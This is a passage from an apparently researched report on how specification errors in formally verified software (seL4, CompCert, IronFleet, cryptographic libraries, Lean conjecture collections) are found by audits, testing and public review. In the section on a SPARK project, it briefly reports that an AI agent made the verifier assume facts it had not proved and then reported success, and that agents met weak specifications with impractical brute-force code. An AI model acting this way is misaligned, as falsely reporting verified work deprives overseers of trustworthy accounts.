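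The seL4 developers also test verified code, and they describe these tests as a check on the specification because the tests compare the kernel's behaviour with what the developers intended. The proof shows that the code follows the specification, so a surprising result means that the specification, or an assumption, permits something unexpected.

seL4 version 15.0.0 fixed a mismatch that such a test could catch. A thread could turn on floating-point arithmetic for itself, but the change took effect only the next time the kernel scheduled that thread (seL4, 2026). The fault may not have affected verified configurations.

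### Wrong assumptions about Arm processors

In July 2026, seL4 version 16.0.0 fixed an error that let a program crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. The seL4 project rates the error critical and lists all previous versions as affected (seL4, 2026). That would mean the error had been in public view for about 12 years, since the project released its code in 2014.

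Processors keep copies of recently used memory in fast storage called caches, and a program can ask the seL4 kernel to update or discard the copies for a page of memory. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, or had an address. If the page was no longer mapped, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the system crashed. A program needed unusual permissions to cause the crash, and the standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give them to ordinary components.

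The 2009 proof shows that the kernel can never crash as long as the proof's assumptions hold. One assumption was that low-level operations, including cache maintenance, do not disturb the memory of the C program. Klein and colleagues noted that this is true only if the kernel uses the operations correctly, but they left correct use outside the proof, so no one had to prove in Isabelle that the page was mapped. To find the error by reading, a reviewer would have had to know how an Arm processor treats cache instructions for unmapped pages and notice that a check was missing.

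In July 2024, seL4 (2024) announced a closely related fix for 64-bit Arm configurations without a proof, in which the kernel crashed when a program asked it to discard cached copies of a page that was not writable. The 32-bit error remained for another two years.

The 2024 release also fixed an error, present since version 4.0.0, in how the kernel cleared memory. The zeros could stay in a cache while main memory still held the old content, so a program that bypassed the cache could read that content. The developers thought the error unlikely to be exploitable, but they wrote that it "breaks functional correctness" in the sense that cleared memory may not look cleared. This is consistent with the count of zero only because the proof assumes that cache management is correct, which puts cache management outside the verified code.

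Version 16.0.0 also fixed an error involving PAR_EL1, an Arm register that holds the result of an address lookup. The kernel didn't save this register when it switched between threads, so one virtual machine could overwrite a value that another was about to read. Verified configurations had the error because the proof assumes that thread switching is correct. The error affected all earlier versions on 32-bit processors and those since 9.0.0 on 64-bit processors.

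Public review did produce a warning here. On 2 March 2024, a GitHub user called JorgeMVP reported that the kernel's use of PAR_EL1 leaked information to virtual machines. The report's title names the function involved, which suggests that JorgeMVP had read the C code. The repair came more than two years later. If the report described the same error, the first three steps of public review had worked and the delay was in the last step, the opposite of what happened with Heartbleed.

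Linux developers made the same mistake. In *arm64*, a change to the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, Zyngier calls the failure to save the PAR_EL1 register "an unfortunate oversight". Two separate teams forgot it, which looks like a shared blind spot. This suggests that an easy way to review hardware assumptions is to check for each error that developers of similar systems have repaired.

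The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also examined nearby code. According to the 2024 release notes, it reported two potential issues in how the kernel locks entries in a table of memory addresses. Neither caused wrong behaviour. In one case the processors apparently ignored the unsuitable instructions, and in the other a missing limit would have mattered only if other code had changed. Such reports are still useful because developers can fix weaknesses before a later change makes them harmful.

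The proof does expose some wrong hardware assumptions. In July 2025 Gerwin Klein corrected a constant for an interrupt controller, the chip that tells the processor when a device needs attention. According to seL4's change record, the wrong value had broken the proof about the C code on the affected platforms. Unlike with the cache error, two formal descriptions disagreed here, so Isabelle could detect the conflict.

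### CompCert and six CPU-years of random testing

CompCert translates C programs into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. Its proof, written in Rocq, shows that the assembly code does what the C program should do, as long as the C program has a defined meaning. The specification must therefore define both C and the assembly language of each processor family.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, their generator of random C programs, for the equivalent of about six years on one processor. They found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code without a warning, all in the unverified front end, which prepares the C program for the verified part. In one case CompCert got the comparison −1 <= (1 && x) wrong, which should always be true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part to cover the conversions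 between number types that had caused trouble, partly because of these reports.

Two further bugs arose because the formal definition of PowerPC assembly language set no limit on the size of a number in an instruction. When a function starts, it reserves memory with an instruction that holds the amount as a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768. CompCert generated one with −44,432. The developers had left out the limit because they expected the assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, to reject numbers that were out of range. It did, so no faulty program resulted.

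Csmith found no errors in CompCert's middle end, the verified part that optimises programs, although it found such errors in every other compiler that Yang and colleagues tested. This result is more informative about the specification than seL4's count of zero errors, because Csmith compares compilers with one another and so doesn't depend on CompCert's specification. Csmith could have detected a wrong definition of C if it made CompCert mistranslate an ordinary program, but not if CompCert still translated programs correctly.

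### Running the definition of C

In *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C* (2012), Campbell, a University of Edinburgh researcher who was not one of CompCert's developers, looked for errors of this kind. The concern was that CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing about a program that the definition gives no meaning to. If the definition lacks a rule for a valid C program, the theorem allows the compiler to translate that program into anything. The specification is then too weak, and to see the error a reader has to notice that a rule is missing or too narrow.

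CompCert's definition of C was a set of logical rules that nobody could run. Campbell wrote an interpreter that applies the rules one step at a time, proved that each step follows them, and ran C programs with it. If the interpreter got stuck on a valid program, the definition was probably wrong.

A very short program exposed an error in CompCert's definition of C. C programs can store a function's location in a variable, called a function pointer, and call the function through it. CompCert's definition did not allow such calls, an error that Campbell's project had already found in a related definition. The compiler itself handled these calls correctly, so no test of the compiler would have exposed the error.

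A second error concerned conditional expressions. The C expression x ? a : b gives a if x is not zero and b otherwise. If a and b have different numeric types, C converts the result to a common type. The definition omitted this conversion and required the chosen value to have the right type already. Campbell found the error by accident, because the fixed support code that accompanies Csmith's random programs contained a conditional expression with an 8-bit and a 32-bit number. The random programs themselves ran without trouble.

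The compiler handled that case properly, because it stores both kinds of number in the same way. But Campbell used the failure to construct a case with a whole number and a floating-point number, and on this one CompCert stopped with an error message. It was a real bug in the verified part of the compiler. The main theorem was still true, since it allows the compiler to reject any program. (A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem too.)

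Campbell then ran tests written for another compiler, GCC, and found that the definition lacked some rules for converting values and did not set global variables to zero at the start, which C requires. CompCert's developers had already noticed the missing conversions. The tests also revealed a deliberate limit on comparing certain pointers. Campbell could not find this limit in the documentation and would otherwise "never have known about" it.

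Campbell's results suggest that running a specification can be a more sensitive test than running the program it describes. The conditional expression passed every test of the compiler but failed when run in the definition, which led to the discovery of a compiler bug. Xavier Leroy, who leads CompCert, later added a similar interpreter to the project, which lets people who can't read Rocq check the definition.

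### Errors that do no harm until something changes

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes later errors, including some that had no effect when found. Several concerned registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. In its last stage, CompCert expands some instructions of its formal assembly language into several real ones, which may use registers as scratch space. The specification has to list every register that an expansion overwrites, so that the rest of the compiler does not keep anything in those registers.

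These register lists were incomplete for 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and RISC-V processors. Apparently no program went wrong, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the missing registers. However, a change to the compiler could have made the error dangerous, and the proof would still have succeeded.

Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of the register that holds the return address, where the program continues after a function ends. A function that calls other functions must save this address first, because each call overwrites it. Many compilers save time by skipping this step in functions that call nothing. If a developer added this optimisation to CompCert for RISC-V, they could prove it correct in Rocq by relying on the specification, in which a certain expanded instruction wrongly leaves the return address unchanged. When the compiled program ran, that instruction would overwrite the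 address and the function would return to the wrong place.

Such an error has no effect until the change, so years of trouble-free use would be little evidence against it. Testing the old compiler wouldn't expose it either, but a test that compared each expanded instruction with its specification could. A reader could in principle find it at any time by comparing the list with the code, but would have to check a detail that affected no program. Reviewers also need to recheck old assumptions whenever a new proof starts to depend on them.

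CompCert's specification similarly assumes that a request for more memory always succeeds, although real computers can run out. A verified optimisation could in theory use this assumption to remove a program's check for a failed request. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does so.

Yang and colleagues reported the PowerPC mistake in 2011, but similar problems with the size of numbers in instructions later appeared in CompCert's code for 64-bit Arm and in CakeML, a verified compiler for another language. In the Arm case, the assembler again rejected the result. Monniaux and Boulmé take the repetition as a sign that people easily forget these limits, and warn that an assembler may not always catch such mistakes.

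Other errors did produce wrong programs. On four processor families, the unverified code that expands a memory-copying instruction incorrectly checked which registers it was using, so CompCert generated incorrect code without a warning. None of the problems that Monniaux and Boulmé list were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions.

They add that academics focus heavily on the logical axioms behind CompCert and on the tool that turns Rocq code into a runnable program, although nobody had found a bug in either that affected the compiler. Proof specialists are less interested in the assembly stage, where most of the bugs were. If public reviewers come mainly from that community, they may concentrate on the safest parts of the system, much as Anderson expected volunteers to test whatever interests them.

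### Who found the errors

The table below lists the errors described above that were in a specification or an assumption, leaving out ordinary bugs in unverified code. Where the sources don't give dates, the table gives the time in public in versions.

| Error | Location | Time in public | Finder | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the size of a number | CompCert, PowerPC definition | Until about 2011 | Yang and colleagues | Random programs |
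| Calls through function pointers had no meaning | CompCert, definition of C | From version 1.7 | Campbell | Running the definition on a short program |
| Wrong rule for conditional expressions | CompCert, definition of C and verified front end | Present in version 1.8.2 | Campbell | Running the definition on Csmith's support code |
| Missing conversions and zeroing of variables | CompCert, definition of C | Present in version 1.8.2 | Campbell; the developers also found the missing conversions | Running the definition on GCC's tests |
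| Incomplete lists of overwritten registers | CompCert, definitions for three processor families | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cleared memory could still show old content | seL4, assumption about caches | From version 4.0.0 to 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Timer settings could revert | seL4, specification or assumptions for virtual machines | Until 2025 | Felizzi and, independently, Barry | Work on the integrity proof, at least in Barry's case |
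| Wrong constant for an interrupt controller | seL4, hardware model | Until July 2025 | Klein made the correction | Failed proof about the C code |
| Crash during cache maintenance | seL4, assumption about caches | About 12 years | Unknown | Unknown |
| PAR_EL1 not saved | seL4, assumption about switching | All earlier versions on 32-bit Arm | JorgeMVP reported a leak in 2024 | Probably reading the C code |

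Outsiders found four of the ten errors, all by running programs. No outsider is known to have found an error by reading the formal specification. The only errors an outsider may have found that way are the three without a known finder and JorgeMVP's, though that one probably came from the C code.

The table is incomplete. Release notes mainly cover changes that affect users, so corrections that developers make during routine proof work, such as Klein's, may appear only in the history of the proof files. Errors that readers reported quietly and developers fixed at once could be missing for the same reason.

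Few people seem to read seL4's specification closely enough to report problems. About ten years after its release, the public repository of specifications and proofs had 97 issues, compared with 625 accepted contributions, according to RepositoryStats' *seL4 / l4v* (2024). The developers will have filed some of those issues themselves. In *Help with navigating the l4v repository*, a mailing-list message, a newcomer to theorem proving asks which files contain the main properties and whether anyone has listed them in ordinary prose.

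By contrast, outsiders regularly report faults in seL4's unverified code. Boettcher, in *x86 seL4 kernel bug*, traced a crash that occurred while running seL4 on Intel processors, and Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality reported and fixed another in 2025. In the announcement of version 17.0.0, the seL4 project thanks Anthropic for reporting several security issues and says the audit strengthened all the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover. So seL4 attracts capable outside reviewers, but most of their known reports concern code. Its record can't show whether careful readers would miss the errors in its specification, because perhaps very few people have read it carefully.

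## Audits of other verified systems

Researchers have also audited verified distributed systems, blockchain software, a file server and cryptographic libraries. They found specification errors in most of these systems, sometimes within hours, although several of the specifications had been public for more than a year. There were few auditors, and most of them tested the specifications as well as reading them.

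### Eight months with three distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several machines. They read the code, specifications and documentation, and ran tests that duplicated or dropped network packets or made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all.

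| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified connecting code | 11 | A line break inside a client's request made a Verdi server run an extra command |

None of the bugs was in a verified protocol, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although the team searched for such bugs for more than eight months. The team counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems. The unverified systems are larger and have far more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the proofs worked.

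The IronFleet error concerns repeated requests. A client that receives no reply sends its request again. If the network lost only the reply, the server receives the same request twice. It should carry out a request such as "add 1 to the counter" only once, which engineers call exactly-once execution. IronFleet's code ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer ignored repeats, and the proof still succeeded. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

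IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution, but they did not consider this a bug. They said that they had known about it, that they had not promised that property, and that the application using the library could remove duplicates itself. They then added a comment to the code to make this clear. The omission is still a specification error if users expected exactly-once execution, and Fonseca and colleagues say that applications generally do. The developers had called the library's 85-line top-level specification easy to inspect, but the missing guarantee was not obvious at first to Fonseca and colleagues, who were studying the system closely.

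The Chapar error was much easier to spot. In a sample program, one client uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and any client that sees the post should also see the photo. The program was supposed to check for the photo, but it checked whether the post was empty instead. It ran this check only if the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. Most programmers who read those few lines carefully would probably notice the error, which suggests that few outsiders had read them.

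### Three ways to test a specification

Goldweber and colleagues designed IronSpec to find such errors with less manual reading. It combines three methods, which the sorting example can illustrate.

A sanity checker looks for obvious gaps in the text of a specification, without running the verifier. It gives its most serious warning if the conditions on the result never mention the input or put no limits on the output. The order-only specification of sorting triggers this warning because it never mentions the input list *a*. The checker gives a medium warning if the specification limits only part of the output.

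The developer can also write small proofs about concrete cases. For example, a sorting specification should reject the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. The verifier fails to prove this for the order-only specification, but it might just need more help with the proof. The developer therefore asks it to prove that the specification accepts [42, 500]. That proof succeeds, which confirms the error. Similar proofs check that a specification accepts correct outputs, so the method can also find specifications that are too strong. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these proofs for small examples, and only 21 needed extra steps to help the verifier.

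The third method, mutation testing, makes a small change to the specification and reruns the original proof. IronSpec keeps only changes that make the specification stricter without making it vacuous. If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than the original specification required, and the developer has to decide whether the original was too weak. For example, IronSpec might replace "<=" with "<" in the sorting specification, so that each number must be larger than the one before. The routine that returns an empty list still passes. A routine that kept both numbers in [2, 2] would fail, so the successful proof shows that this one loses numbers.

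Someone still has to interpret the results. Of 61 changes that survived all the checks, Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 to be false alarms, because the freedom they exposed was intended. Mutation testing can also miss an error, as it did when the team paired a faulty sorting specification with a correct routine.

The team applied IronSpec to six open-source verified systems and found ten specification errors, with at least one in every system.

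| System | Errors | What was wrong | Source of the first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logic problems | 2 | One routine could ignore its input, and another could return partly arbitrary output | Sanity checker |
| Eth2.0, a formal model of Ethereum | 1 | A routine could return partly arbitrary output | Sanity checker |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Encryption and decryption could each return a single zero byte for any input | Sanity checker |
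| QBFT, an Ethereum consensus protocol | 3 | The model of attackers was wrong in two ways, and a routine for new blocks was too loosely specified | Small proofs |
| Distributed Validator, which shares an Ethereum task among several machines | 1 | The model of attackers was too loose about the statements they can create | Mutation testing |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Two operations could always return an error | Mutation testing |

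The code appeared to be correct despite the five specification errors in TrueSat, Eth2.0 and the AWS library, so ordinary use and testing would not have exposed them. To show that the errors mattered, Goldweber and colleagues wrote bad programs that also met the specifications, such as an encryption routine that threw the message away. The daisy-nfsd error could likewise allow a different, incorrect program to meet the specification.

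The systems' authors confirmed all ten errors, although daisy-nfsd's authors already knew about theirs. The auditors were not experts in these systems. They found the daisy-nfsd error one to two hours after first looking at the code, and took less than an hour to follow up each medium warning that led to an error. For QBFT and Distributed Validator, a thorough set of small proofs took up to several days.

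### Three errors that cancelled out

QBFT lets the computers in a network agree on the next block of transactions even if attackers control some of them. A computer that commits to a block signs it with a "commit seal", and a block with enough seals is final. The proof depends on a model of what attackers can do. The model should allow attackers to send anything, including copies of seals they have received, except forged seals from honest computers.

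The specification departed from this in three ways:

- Attackers could copy seals from only some kinds of message. If the seals arrived in a proposal for a new block, attackers could not reuse them.
- Attackers could put honest computers' seals in a proposal without ever having received those seals, which amounts to forgery.
- The routine that creates new blocks had such a loose specification that even an honest computer could propose a block that already carried a full set of seals.

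The second and third errors let false seals into proposals, but the first error stopped attackers from taking them out and using them to pass off a block as final. The proof of the main safety guarantee, that the blockchain stays consistent, therefore succeeded.

When Goldweber and colleagues allowed attackers to copy seals from any message, the proof failed. They then constructed a case in which the attackers broke the safety guarantee. The original proof had therefore covered weaker attackers than its authors intended. The case depends on forged seals, so it does not show that QBFT is unsafe in practice.

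The error was in the attacker model, so a reader who checked only the safety guarantee would have missed it. Mutation testing of the guarantee found nothing either. Mutations of the attacker model, however, suggested that the proof would still pass with no attackers. The team had classed these mutations as false alarms, because restricting attackers cannot make the system less safe. But the result made them suspect that the attackers were already too restricted, and small proofs confirmed this.

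### Altering the code and counting the outputs

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automated what Fonseca and colleagues had done to IronFleet by hand. It makes small changes to the code, such as deleting a statement, without changing the specification. If the program then behaves differently but the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover the behaviour that changed.

One example program is meant to return every item that appears in both of two lists. Its specification requires every item in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require every item in both lists to be in the result. If the tool deletes the step that adds items, the program always returns an empty list and still satisfies the specification.

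Amaral and colleagues applied the tool to 794 Dafny programs and read 284 of the surviving changes. They found five weak specifications, one per 241 lines of code and about one per 57 changes read. The rate per change was low because many surviving changes either don't affect the program's behaviour or affect something the author deliberately left open.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces evidence, which anyone can recheck, that a specification is strong or weak. In the paper, a specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To prove that a specification is weak, the tool supplies a second program that also meets it and an input for which the two programs give different results. To prove that it is strong, the tool uses the verifier to show that any two outputs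 allowed for the same input are equal.

In one case, a routine is meant to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always answers 0 therefore passes, even for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 and whose maximum step is 1, which needs 462 more rungs. The collection containing this problem had labelled the specification strong.

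Silva and colleagues determined whether the specifications of 3,910 routines from two collections of test problems were weak, and found that 3,323, or 85%, were. This figure does not carry over to systems that people rely on, because the routines were exercises. A specification that allows several outputs may also be what its author wanted. A route planner, for instance, may return any one of several equally short routes.

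The human labels are more informative about review. In the hand-labelled collection, 20 of 218 labels disagreed with the proofs, and in 19 of those cases people had labelled a weak specification as strong. This resembles the bias towards acceptance in some of the reading experiments. However, the labellers may have used a looser definition of "strong", and if they labelled most specifications as strong, most of their mistakes would be of this kind anyway.

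### Specifications written by AI agents

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,705 Lean specifications across 43 projects, prepared to test how well AI agents can build verified software. AI agents drafted the specifications, and the researchers reviewed them. Thirteen of the projects were translated from existing verified software. The other thirty came from Python libraries, and the agents wrote new specifications for them based on the documentation and tests.

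The researchers then had two AI systems, Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex, audit the specifications. The auditors tried to prove that a specification was false for the reference code, that no program could meet it, or that it contradicted another one. They found 38 defects in nine projects. In one project, a specification required a decoder to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order, but another required it to accept "=", which is in that range, as padding.

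The audit shows what AI drafting and the researchers' own review had missed. It was not a test of public review, because it took place before the specifications were released.

Claude found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which would leave about two undetected. This estimate is probably too low because both auditors are large language models and used the same method, so they may well miss the same defects. If their detections are correlated with an odds ratio of 4, the estimate of undetected defects rises from 1.6 to 6.4. The defects were also not independent of each other, since 16 were mistranslations in a single project.

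A larger problem is that the estimate covers only specifications that are false or contradictory. If a specification is too weak, the code meets it and the auditors have nothing to disprove. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot show the specifications are complete. When they later tested AI agents on the repaired specifications, three of the agents replaced an efficient method of assigning tasks with a program that tries every possible assignment. That program met all 19 specifications for the project but would be far too slow for real use.

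The audit also caught a mistake in a repair. The researchers had drafted a correction to four specifications about counting bits, but the second AI auditor showed that the corrected versions were still false for very long inputs. The researchers then adopted a different correction and proved that the reference code met the new specifications, so they did not have to rely on the auditors finding no more counterexamples.

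*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a language for high-reliability programs. The verifier confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but some of the software was still wrong. One routine for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed the official test examples for the smallest set, but those for the larger sets exposed the error.

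Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the agents had proved only that the FrodoKEM code was free of run-time errors, such as reading outside a list. The proved specification did not cover what the routine should compute, so it was too weak for any parameter set. The project's code for SSH, a protocol for remote logins, had a similar fault. It combined two values in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys, and the first encrypted message failed when the code communicated with OpenSSH, an independent program.

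The team found both faults by comparing the software with something its agents had not written. A human reviewer also noticed that an agent had made the verifier assume facts the agent had failed to prove, and had then reported success.

### Verified contracts with money at stake

Outsiders have a strong incentive to examine smart contracts, because an attacker can make millions from a flaw and someone who reports it can earn a large reward. Notional Finance, whose lending contract had the vacuous specification mentioned earlier, had commissioned three audits and a formal verification. An outside researcher still found a critical flaw in January 2022, according to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*.

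The contract kept a list of the currencies in each account and could record one separately as a special currency. A user could deposit DAI, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, while another currency was special, and then make DAI special instead. The contract failed to remove DAI from the ordinary list, so it counted the deposit twice as security for loans. The researcher showed on a private copy of the blockchain that an attacker could take all 26.2 million DAI from one of Notional's markets. Notional confirmed the report in less than an hour and paid $1 million.

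A specification that forbade the special currency from also appearing in the list would have ruled this out. Goldweber and colleagues cite a post-mortem whose title gives the cause as "a tautological invariant", a condition that holds whatever the program does. IronSpec's small proofs might have exposed the flaw, because the invariant would have accepted an account with the same currency in both places.

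Immunefi does not mention the specification, and the researcher may have read only the code. The case is good evidence for paying outsiders to attack a verified system, but we can learn little from it about how well they read specifications.

*When Invariants Aren't*, by Barry and Kirstein, reports that a certain relationship between quantities in the contracts behind DAI does not always hold. People had believed since 2018 that it did, and even that this was provable. DAI had been in use since November 2019, and by May 2022 it was worth about $6.5 billion. Barry and Kirstein remark that any bugs in contracts that old should have come to light long before, much as Linus's law would predict.

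### A dispute over verified cryptography

The best example of outsiders finding specification errors by reading comes from libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen maintains. Libcrux includes a partly verified implementation of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way that should resist attacks by quantum computers.

On 5 February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. A week later Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Symbolic Software responded the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs and reports two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM. Both errors had been in public view for 18 months, since the first version of the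 specification file was published on 12 August 2024.

One error concerned rounding. ML-KEM stores some numbers in compressed form and later expands them. A compressed number x with d bits becomes

3329 × x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number

To round when dividing by N, a program can add N/2 and then drop the fraction. The expansion formula divides by 2^d, but the specification always added 1,664, which is the right amount when dividing by 3,329, as the compression formula just above it does. With d = 1, the specification expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0.

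Symbolic Software made a mistake here too. It says that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input when d is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11, but when d = 11 both formulas expand 0 to 0 and agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The specification was still wrong. Mistakes like this are why authors need to check reviewers' reports as well.

The other error was in the encryption formula. ML-KEM converts some polynomials into a different form to speed up multiplication, and it has to convert the product back before adding it to anything in the ordinary form. The specification left out the conversion back. A comment in the program described this step correctly, and two similar formulas nearby in the specification included it.

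The program was correct in both places where the specification was wrong, so a proof comparing the two should have failed, but nobody had completed one. The project's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant part without checking it, while a status page listed that part as verified. Readers could have found the two errors from the specification alone, but they had to read the build settings to learn why no proof had exposed them.

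Bhargavan wrote the reply before these findings appeared, so it does not address them. The reply may also be literally true, since the errors were in the specification and the code was correct. Bhargavan says that libcrux is still a pre-release library with many unverified parts, and that most bugs in verified libraries occur in unverified code. In HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, the developers found errors in the high-level specifications twice in nine years. This is one of the few long-term counts of specification errors, although it includes only the errors they noticed.

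Symbolic Software sells security audits and benefits from publicity, but anyone can compare the formulas with the published standard. The firm later reported larger counts, including sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects in *The Verification Facade* (2026). *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Kobeissi, who works at the firm, covers thirteen in two of Cryspen's libraries, nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says Amazon's and Cryspen's projects differ considerably in how they document their limits and whether they run their proofs automatically.

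Reporting the errors also led to conflict. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes for the earlier vulnerabilities and later adopted them. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient while the company investigates. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories," referring to the official security notices.

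### How much the audits count against public review

Nobody knows how many people had read these specifications before the auditors did. Goldweber and colleagues date the QBFT specification to 2021, about three years before they published the errors they found in it. As with seL4, the errors may have remained because readers missed them or because few people read the specifications.

A competent reader could have checked the rounding formula against the ML-KEM standard in a few minutes, so the error probably survived because few people made the comparison. To see the full effect of QBFT's errors, however, a reader had to notice a restriction on what attackers could do, then work out how it hid two other mistakes in separate parts of the specification. Extra readers would help much less with errors like these unless someone gave them a method for finding them.

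For IronFleet and daisy-nfsd, the authors already knew about the gaps that outsiders had to rediscover. Listing known gaps beside each specification would have taken the authors very little effort and let reviewers spend their time on other errors.

The audits do not compare testing fairly with reading, because nobody gave a comparable group of readers the same specifications and the same number of hours. Researchers are also more likely to publish an audit that finds something, and many of the audited systems are research prototypes. Still, Goldweber and colleagues found errors in all six systems they tried, so errors that a few days of testing could find had remained after publication.

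Testing by outsiders also depends on what the developer publishes besides the specification. Mutation testing requires the code and a proof that the tester can rerun, and the libcrux findings depended partly on the build settings. If a developer publishes only the specification, outsiders can read it and try small proofs about it, but they cannot check whether the real proof would still pass with a stricter specification or with broken code.

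## Error counts in public collections of formal statements

Public collections of formal mathematics come closer to a direct test of public review than audits of verified systems, which rarely show whether readers missed an error or never looked. The collections contain thousands of statements that anyone may read, most with an informal original for comparison, and their version histories record the corrections. Their main limitation is that nobody records who read a statement and saw nothing wrong.

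Many of the statements have no formal proof yet, because the collections exist to give people and AI systems something to prove. A misformalisation, the mathematical counterpart of a specification error, is a formal statement that differs in meaning from its informal original.

### Formal Conjectures

In May 2025 Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, to which anyone can contribute. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2 October 2026 the collection had 3,604 formal statements and 511 merged fixes for misformalisations.

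Dividing 511 by 3,604 gives 14%, but this is not an error rate, because the fixes have accumulated since the project began and leave out every error that nobody has found. One statement can also need several fixes. Problem 128 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős needed at least four. A single fix to a shared definition can repair many statements.

The result also depends on what one counts. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, give a total of 7,559 statements, which includes small tests and supporting facts, and 291 fixed misformalisations. That would be 4%. They sorted the 291 by cause:

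| Where the error arose | Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresents the original | 140 | A condition in the original is missing |
| Translation into Lean | Overlooks how Lean defines something | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the zero coefficients beyond a polynomial's highest power |
| Translation into Lean | Syntax | 9 | Brackets in the wrong place |
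| Unstated convention | Original leaves out something experts assume | 23 | The original means "for all sufficiently large N" |
| Source | Statement changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" became "equal to" |
| Source | Mathematical mistake | 1 | A missing upper limit makes the problem trivial |

In 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%, the original was accurate and explicit. Someone who knew Lean and compared the two texts carefully could have found these errors without solving the problem.

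Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution, and six outside experts audited the first batch before its release. Mathematicians report mistakes they notice later. Automated provers, including DeepMind's AlphaProof, regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. When a prover succeeds on an open problem, a person inspects the result, and most of these successes turn out to result from misformalised statements.

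Firsching and colleagues do not report how many errors each group found or how long the errors lasted. The collection was 17 months old in October 2026, so none of its errors could have been public for longer than that.

A random sample gives better evidence of the error rate. Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements, excluding open problems, and found 14 that did not match their originals. Seven differed slightly but were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 22%, and the audit may have missed some errors. The rate for research problems may be higher, because 43 of the 100 statements were tests or supporting facts, nearly all of which have proofs.

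### When subtraction stops at zero

Many of the 103 errors about Lean's definitions involve zero. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them must return a natural number, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0.

Suppose that someone wants to state that x² − 2y² is never zero when x and y are natural numbers and y is positive. This is true because the square root of 2 is irrational. A natural translation is

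```
theorem no_solution (x y : ℕ) (hy : 0 < y) :
  x^2 - 2 * y^2 ≠ 0
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and "hy" names the condition that y is positive. The formula looks like the original but is false. If x and y are both 1, the left-hand side is 1 − 2, which Lean evaluates to 0. If the existence of such numbers had been an open question, an AI prover could have "solved" it with x = y = 1.

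There are two easy repairs. The author can replace ℕ with ℤ, the integers, which include negative numbers. Or the author can avoid subtraction and write

```
x^2 ≠ 2 * y^2
```

Anyone who tries to prove the faulty version will probably find the counterexample quickly. The same rule is harder to notice when it affects a theorem's conditions. A theorem that begins "suppose n − 5 < 0" is vacuous if n is a natural number, because the result of that subtraction in Lean is never below zero. A prover can then prove any conclusion, and the author may not recognize the easy proof as a sign of an error.

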